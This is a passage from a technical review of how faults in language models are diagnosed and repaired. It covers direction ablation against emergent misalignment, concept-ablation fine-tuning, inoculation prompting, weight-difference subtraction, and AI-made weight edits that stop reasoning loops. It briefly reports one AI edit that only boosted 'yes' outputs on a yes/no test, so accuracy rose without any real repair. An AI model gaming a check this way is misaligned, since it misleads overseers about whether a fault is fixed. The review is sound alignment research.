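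Experiments show that the direction affects behaviour. When one model's direction was added to the activations of another model that shared only its pretraining, 2.8% of the second model's answers were misaligned, compared with 1.1% for random directions. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the model's own direction from the most important layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Removing the model's own direction from every layer reduced them to 3.1% but made the answers somewhat less coherent.

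Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models fine-tuned on different data arrive at similar misalignment directions. Drake and Eberstadt found less agreement after rescaling the activations. They did this because activations vary strongly along some directions on all text, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. After rescaling, the directions for insecure code and medical advice had a similarity of 0.27, and the other pairs of topics had similarities between 0.03 and 0.12. The similarity for financial advice and extreme sports fell from 0.57 to 0.04. Directions from repeated training runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84, so noise can't explain the low values.

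Removing one direction is unlikely to fix every case. For example, removing the direction for insecure code from the medical model did not reduce its misaligned answers.

### Keeping a direction out of the training

If fine-tuning uses an unwanted direction as a shortcut, one can try to block the shortcut. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) call their version concept-ablation fine-tuning. They identify directions for unwanted concepts with sparse autoencoders or principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. During fine-tuning, they replace an activation h with

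h − (d·h)d

where d is the unwanted direction, with length 1. This removes the component along d, so changing that component at that point no longer affects the loss, and training has no reason to strengthen it. After training, they stop removing the direction and test the model as it is.

According to Drake and Eberstadt, this method cut emergent misalignment from training on insecure code roughly tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Their own variant, which uses a single direction taken from the model's misaligned answers, also reduced misalignment.

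A seemingly similar intervention increased misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on bad medical advice and, throughout training, pushed its activations away from the misalignment direction by a fixed amount. The finished model gave misaligned answers 49.7% of the time, averaged over three runs, compared with 24.2% without the push and 15.5% to 19.4% with pushes along random directions.

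For example, suppose the training data reward a component of 3 along d. If the researchers subtract 4 throughout training, the weights have to supply 7, and all 7 remain when the subtraction stops. If the researchers add 3 instead, the weights have nothing left to learn along d. Chen and colleagues (2025) add the direction during training to keep models from acquiring unwanted traits, and this works even though it looks like training the model to misbehave.

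Drake and Eberstadt take the result as a warning that removing a direction can backfire when the training data are openly harmful. But the experiment subtracted a fixed amount of the direction, whereas concept-ablation fine-tuning projects the direction out. The weights can compensate for a fixed subtraction but not directly for a projection, so the experiment doesn't show that concept-ablation fine-tuning would fail on medical advice.

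Inoculation prompting, which Tan and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a simpler alternative. The training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, so the model can learn to produce it on request without changing how it behaves by default. Developers then leave the request out when they use the model. In Drake and Eberstadt's tests with insecure code, this reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero, and the coherence of the model's code rose from 65% to 87%. The method requires no access to activations, but developers have to know in advance what unwanted behaviour the model might learn from the data. Any method based on directions has to do at least as well to justify the extra work.

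### Choosing where an adapter acts

Restricting the adapter to certain parts of the model can also limit side effects. Thinking Machines found that adapting only the MLPs works about as well as adapting everything, with 30% fewer adapter weights at rank 256. But this finding applies to training in general and doesn't show where a particular fault is located. For located faults, the clearest evidence is still from Guo and colleagues' work on facts, which found that fine-tuning the MLPs that look up an athlete's sport produced more robust changes than fine-tuning other parts.

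Xie and Alanwar use the weights to limit how strongly each layer may change. At equal overall size, changes in layers above their threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as changes in layers below it. Xie and Alanwar therefore based each layer's limit on its threshold. In the model most prone to forgetting, these limits reduced forgetting by 62% without hurting performance on the new task. Calculating them requires a singular value decomposition of each matrix but no trial runs. This practical use of weight inspection protects the model's other abilities but doesn't locate a fault.

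### Subtracting an unwanted change

A developer can also try to remove a behaviour by teaching it to a copy of the model and then reversing the lesson. If W₀ is a weight matrix of the original model and W₁ the same matrix after training on, say, flattery, the weight difference is W₁ − W₀. To make another version of the model less flattering, one subtracts a multiple of this difference from its matrix W:

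W′ = W − λ(W₁ − W₀)

In the simplest case, W is W₁. Setting λ to 1 then restores the original model exactly, but also removes anything useful that the same training taught. In every other case, the method assumes that if adding a change increases flattery, subtracting it reduces flattery. A model's nonlinear functions don't guarantee this. Suppose training raises the input to a ReLU neuron that contributes to flattery from 1 to 5. Subtracting the full difference from the original model gives an input of −3, so the neuron outputs zero and stops contributing to flattery, but it also stops doing anything else it did on such inputs.

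As an adapter is scaled up, its effects can quickly stop being proportional to its strength. Xie and Alanwar measured the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia text with a rank-256 maths adapter. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity was 6.3 at half the adapter's normal strength, 7.2 at normal strength, 13.7 at double and 15,562 at four times. The strength λ therefore needs tuning, with tests of unrelated abilities at each value.

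Subtracting only part of a difference can be safer. Shuttleworth and colleagues, for example, reduced intruder dimensions, which removed a component that caused forgetting and kept what the model had learned about maths. Misalignment may be harder to isolate. Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest singular directions of the change made by full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose steadily as they kept more directions, up to 256, the most they tested. Because the behaviour is spread over so many directions, subtracting one or two outer products is unlikely to remove it.

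### Corrective training

Further training on good examples is the standard for judging all these methods. Drake and Eberstadt note that Wang and colleagues (2025) realigned a misaligned GPT-4o with a small amount of such training. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 examples of safe financial advice were enough to realign their model, which then seemed to resist a second round of bad advice. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid realignment disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. Further training can bring back bad behaviour, whichever method corrected it.

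Corrective training can also have side effects. To realign a model, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) merges the misaligned adapter into it, then trains a new rank-32 adapter on aligned examples. The same sequence of merging and retraining caused intruder dimensions to accumulate in RoBERTa. A model that passes every test for the original fault may therefore have lost other abilities, which only tests of those abilities would reveal.

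## Can a diagnosed fault be repaired with a small weight edit?

Someone who knows what better answers look like can train an adapter to correct a fault without knowing its cause. In 2026, several researchers, or AI models working for them, instead looked for the cause of a fault and then changed selected weights directly, without gradient training.

### Stopping a model from looping

The best-known case is in the MIT blog post in which GPT-6 Astra also read the weights of small networks. The faulty model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has about 800 million weights and 24 layers. In thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before answering, it often repeats itself until it reaches the limit on output length. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* calls this a known bug, and Kundu notes that the model's documentation warns of it. On MATH-500, a test of 500 maths problems,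 93% of the answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens and the model scored 7.9%.

Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python but could not use gradients. It had a budget of 10, 25 or 50 "forward passes", a misleading term for batches in which the original and edited models wrote full answers to about 64 practice problems. Fifty passes could produce 100 million tokens from each model. The successful session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

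Astra traced the loops to one direction that the MLPs of layers 15 and 19 write to the residual stream. In each of these layers, it subtracted the direction from the output vectors of 64 neurons. Let W be the layer's output matrix, with 1,024 rows and one column for each of its 3,584 neurons. If d is the direction, the edit is

W′ = W − dcᵀ

where c says how much of d to subtract from each column and is zero for all but 64 of them. For example, let d be (1, 0) and take two neurons with output vectors (3, 1) and (2, 5). Removing their components along d leaves (0, 1) and (0, 5), so c is (3, 2).

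Astra subtracted a multiple of d from each column. The change in each layer is therefore a single outer product, dcᵀ, which has rank one whatever the multiples are. It changes 64 × 1,024 = 65,536 weights per layer, or 131,072 in all, which is 0.016% of the model. ROME's fact edits have the same form, but ROME searches for a vector that produces a chosen answer, while this edit subtracts something the MLPs already write.

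The table shows the scores on MATH-500, on simpler word problems (GSM8K) and on following instructions (IFEval), with one session per budget.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | MATH-500 answers at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.9% | 13.8% | 21.0% | 93.0% |
| Edited, 10 passes | 12.3% | 25.7% | 49.0% | 87.2% |
| Edited, 25 passes | 14.1% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 86.4% |
| Edited, 50 passes | 48.1% | 67.1% | 62.3% | 33.1% |

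The edit did not teach the model any maths. When Kundu tested the original model himself, every MATH-500 answer it finished was correct, so its score depended on how often it stopped. The MIT team also gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, which reaches its limit in only 8.5% of answers. Gemma's score started at 6.8% and never rose above 7.7%. The Russian news report *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra did not come from one local fault that an edit could remove.

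### A different repair with a similar effect

Kundu gave the same task to Claude Opus 5.5, with the same tests and sampling settings. His prompt did not mention looping or any layer. He also gave Claude average activations from each layer, which the MIT team, judging by their description, did not do. In its first practice batch, Claude found that most answers hit the limit and nearly all of these kept repeating phrases starting with "Wait".

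Claude then changed how the model turns its final vector into words. First, it multiplied the scale of the last normalisation step by s = 0.6 or 0.68, which multiplies every logit by s. This has the same effect as a change in sampling temperature, the number T by which a sampler divides the logits before the softmax. The MIT settings used T = 0.6, and

sz/0.6 = z/(0.6/s)

for any logit z, so s = 0.6 raises the effective temperature to 1.0. (It also strengthens a penalty on tokens the model has already used, from 1.5 to 2.5.) If "Wait" leads its only rival by 3 logits, the model picks the rival about 0.7% of the time at a temperature of 0.6 and 4.7% at 1.0. A higher temperature therefore gives the model more chances to leave a loop.

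Second, in the sessions with 25 and 50 passes, Claude scaled down the vocabulary vectors for "Wait" and scaled up the one for the marker that ends the reasoning. The 50-pass edit changed five of these vectors and the normalisation scale, a total of 6,144 weights. That is far fewer than Astra changed, but the edit isn't low-rank. Scaling the normalisation has the same effect as multiplying the whole unembedding matrix by 0.68, so the equivalent change to the matrix has as high a rank as the matrix itself.

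Kundu also tested the normalisation change alone. The last column shows how many MATH-500 answers ended in actual repetition.

| Model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | At the limit | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.7% | 11.6% | 22.2% | 93.3% | 89.7% |
| Edited, 10 passes | 51.4% | 67.4% | 48.9% | 39.1% | 4.3% |
| Edited, 25 passes | 55.2% | 64.8% | 43.6% | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Edited, 50 passes | 58.1% | 68.2% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 7.1% |
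| Normalisation × 0.6 only | 22.1% | 42.7% | 45.8% | 76.9% | 27.7% |
| Normalisation × 0.68 only | 20.9% | 39.4% | 52.2% | 79.0% | 54.4% |

The temperature change accounts for about a third of the gain on MATH-500, half on GSM8K and nearly all on IFEval. By itself, it mostly replaces exact repetition with rambling answers that still reach the length limit. The rest of the maths gain comes from making the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning.

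(A bug in Kundu's software prevented the 10-pass session from saving changes to the vocabulary vectors, but Claude got a similar effect by changing 18.5 million weights in the last four layers.) Claude found nothing that helped on Gemma 3 270M either.

### Did either edit find the cause?

Two quite different edits each stopped most of the loops, so success alone doesn't show that either one corrected *the* cause. In each loop, some internal state makes "Wait" likely, the model writes it, and the longer text recreates that state. Breaking this cycle at any point ends the loop. Similarly, an edit can override a fact that other layers store.

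Astra's edit might act on the model's internal state, and Claude's on which words it outputs. Claude considered an internal edit but decided against it because the difference in activations between looping and finished answers also reflected how hard the problems were and how the model normally reasons. That difference was nearly perpendicular to the vocabulary directions Claude changed, with cosine similarities of at most 0.06. This is consistent with the two repairs acting on separate steps, though Kundu did not measure the direction Astra found. One test would be to add Astra's direction to the activations on a problem the model normally finishes, which should start a loop if the direction drives looping.

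A related objection is that the fault depends on the sampling settings. Goworek and colleagues cite a critic, Pyke, who found that the gain from the edit shrinks sharply under other settings. Kundu's first trial supports this, since the unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1.0, more than twice its score at 0.6. Even if Astra's edited model kept its 48.1% at a temperature of 1.0, the gain would fall from 40 points to 28.5.

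That is still a large gain, and the normalisation control suggests that temperature can't replace the whole repair. A more serious alternative to the edit is to turn thinking mode off, which is the default in the model's chat format. With thinking off, none of the 256 answers in Kundu's check on four easy prompts reached the limit, and half were no longer than about 500 tokens. He gives no MATH-500 score for this setting, so it isn't clear whether the edited model beats the unedited one with thinking off.

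### Repetition in Gemma 4

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar fault in four of Google's Gemma 4 models, which appears when someone asks for a long factual list. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 right and then filled the remaining 41 places with "Volans".

For each model, the team recorded an answer that looped and removed the attention or MLP output of one layer at a time to see how the probability of the repeated token changed. They then ranked neurons by gradient times activation and tried out edits on full answers. To edit a neuron, they multiplied its output vector w by a number α, which changes the output matrix to

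W′ = W + (α − 1)weᵀ

where e has a 1 in the neuron's position and zeros elsewhere. This has rank one. Setting α to 0 removes the neuron, and setting it to −1 reverses its effect.

In E2B, reversing a single neuron in layer 10 stopped all 13 loops among the 128 answers that the team used to choose the edit. On 96 new answers, it only reduced the loops from 6 to 4, because it prevented five and caused three. The team preferred a version that also amplified a second neuron. Here are the results of the preferred edits on 96 new answers per model:

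| Model | Parts changed | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |

The 26B model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. For the 31B model, the team combined 1,000 neurons ranked on one prompt with 100 ranked on another. Because 38 neurons were on both lists, the edit removed 1,062 in total. Removing that many is hard to describe as repairing one mechanism.

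The team also made five random edits of the same kind and size for each model. The chosen edits clearly beat the random ones in E4B, and in one of the two thinking modes in E2B and 31B. They did not in the 26B model, so the drop from 9 to 6 there is little evidence that the team found the right experts.

The diagnosis was unreliable. When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the analysis on six other looping answers per model, the most important layer never matched the one they had first chosen. Even between answers to the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. In E2B, the layer-removal tests implicated layers 13 to 15, but the best edits were in layers 10 and 12. Hase and colleagues had found the same mismatch when editing facts.

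Reducing loops doesn't always improve answers. With the two-neuron edit, E2B's lists covered 69.5% of the correct items, down from 79.5%. When allowed longer outputs, the two largest models often replaced repetition with endless self-correction about facts they could not recall, such as episode titles, which the edit cannot supply.

The team compared the edits with two alternatives. The first was a repetition penalty, a sampling setting that makes tokens less likely once the model has used them. At a strength of 1.30, it ruined E4B's code, and 22 of 30 answers to one coding prompt ran to the length limit in increasingly broken syntax. At 1.15, it reduced repetition in several cases and left the code intact, so the failure at 1.30 is only a weak argument for editing weights instead.

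The second alternative was preference training, which teaches a model to choose a better token where a loop would begin. On 400 prompts for Qwen3.5-4B, a larger relative of the model that Astra repaired, an edit to 100 neurons reduced repetitive answers from 181 to 104, while training eliminated them. Many answers still ran to the limit, but the number that ended naturally rose from 95 to 166 with the edit and to 189 with training. Training needed 20,000 generated examples and did harm if continued too long. On E4B, where the same procedure produced only about 2,000 examples, training gave no net improvement, while the edit to three neurons removed most loops.

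### Repairs that depended on leftover digits

Nobody knows what the weights of Qwen or Gemma would have been without the fault, so it is impossible to say whether an edit restored them. Aluguvelly (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming for Vision-Language Model Repair*, solved this by damaging two small models that answer questions about pictures, SmolVLM-256M and LFM2-VL-450M, and asking Astra to repair them. The main fault had three parts:

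- It multiplied a quarter of the rows of one matrix by unknown factors. This matrix, the projector, passes image information to the language model.
- It added noise to 1% of the weights in a matrix of the image encoder.
- It reversed the signs of some rows in the language model.

Astra received the damaged weights, some labelled examples and a limited number of accuracy scores, but no hint about where the damage was. In SmolVLM, its edits raised average accuracy from 38.5% to 83.9%, about the same as the undamaged models' 83.3%. The edits restored all 1,769,472 rescaled weights to their exact original values. In LFM2-VL, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 72.5%, compared with 75.0% before the damage.

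These repairs relied on a side effect of how Aluguvelly made the faults. The original weights had 16-bit precision, but Aluguvelly used 32-bit arithmetic to damage some of them, which left extra digits in only those weights. In a decimal analogy, if every original weight has two decimal places, multiplying a row of 0.25, 0.40 and 0.31 by 1.37 gives 0.3425, 0.548 and 0.4247. The extra digits show which row is damaged, and they disappear when the row is divided by the right factor.

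When Aluguvelly rounded the damaged weights back to 16 bits, the models answered every test question the same way as before. The fault was still there, but Astra could no longer repair it. In SmolVLM, five of six sessions ended without an edit, and average accuracy reached only 38.8%. In LFM2-VL, some sessions still found the rescaled rows because the factors were larger, but none found the noise, and accuracy rose by 3.6 points instead of 17.1.

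The edit in one LFM2-VL session only scaled up the input vectors for "yes", as no defect had been found. The test questions all had yes-or-no answers, and the edit raised the number of correct answers by twelve. It would look like a partial repair if judged only by accuracy.

To confirm that the digits mattered, Aluguvelly took the rounded models and shifted each damaged weight by the smallest step that 32-bit numbers allow. This changed none of the models' answers, but Astra's edits targeted the damaged weights again. When Aluguvelly instead shifted healthy weights in SmolVLM the same way, none of the edits touched a damaged weight.

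Rescaling weights leaves fainter evidence through rounding. For example, multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9, and rescaled weights have similar gaps. Astra used these gaps in SmolVLM once the prompt suggested comparing such patterns across rows. On six further damaged copies, this hint raised accuracy by 19.7 points, compared with 0.7 for an equally general but irrelevant hint. The relevant hint also led Astra to edit all six copies when they were healthy. Faults that swapped rows or columns left no unusual values, and Astra never found them without help.

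Astra could use all of this evidence without knowing what the weights compute. Aluguvelly's result means that an AI model can be much better at diagnosing planted faults than natural ones. It doesn't explain away the repairs to Qwen and Gemma, because their looping arose in ordinary training, which would not mark the faulty weights with extra digits.

Training raised accuracy more than editing did on the rounded models. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for the damaged matrix gained 25.3 points, and full training of that matrix gained 36.5. Training was therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the model to work. However, both forms of training compensated for the damage without moving the matrix closer to its original values, whereas the edits Astra made with the hint undid 84% of the damage to the matrix on average.

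### A procedure for debugging weights

These cases suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to repair a fault and learn something about its cause.

1. **Reproduce the fault.** Record the prompts and sampling settings, and measure the fault separately from its symptoms. Kundu's separate counts of repetition and limit hits revealed that many edited models still rambled.
2. **Locate it.** Repeat the analysis on several examples, since the neurons that matter most in one looping answer may not matter in the next.
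3. **Predict the edit's effect.** Write down beforehand which outputs should change, by roughly how much, and which should stay the same.
4. **Make the edit.** Keep the original weights, and make random edits of the same size for comparison.
5. **Test it on held-out and unrelated tasks.** Include tasks that the model already did well.
6. **Compare it with other remedies.** Try a different prompt, a sampling change and a trained adapter.

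In Kundu's account of the MIT repair, Astra reproduced and located the fault, and the team tested the result on new problems. The account includes no prediction, no random edits and no comparison with other remedies. The original model did badly on all three tests, so they were unlikely to reveal damage to abilities that had been intact.

Kundu used the same three tests and added the comparison with a sampling change, but did not try a prompt or an adapter. Claude's edits did not identify the internal source of the loops.

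Lazaridis and colleagues came closest to following the full procedure. They used new prompts, general benchmarks and random edits, and compared their edits with a sampling change and with training. They also found that rewording the prompt did not stop the loops. However, they skipped the prediction step and instead chose each edit by trying many and keeping the best. Four of their six new prompts were also rewordings of old ones, so it is unclear whether the edits help with other kinds of list.

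Aluguvelly compared the edits with training and checked them against the original weights, but did not compare them with changing the damaged model's prompt. In something close to a prediction test, Astra wrote general repair programs from unrounded weights, and Aluguvelly ran them on newly damaged models without feedback. The programs restored at least 98.6% of the rescaled weights exactly, but made no edits once the weights were rounded.
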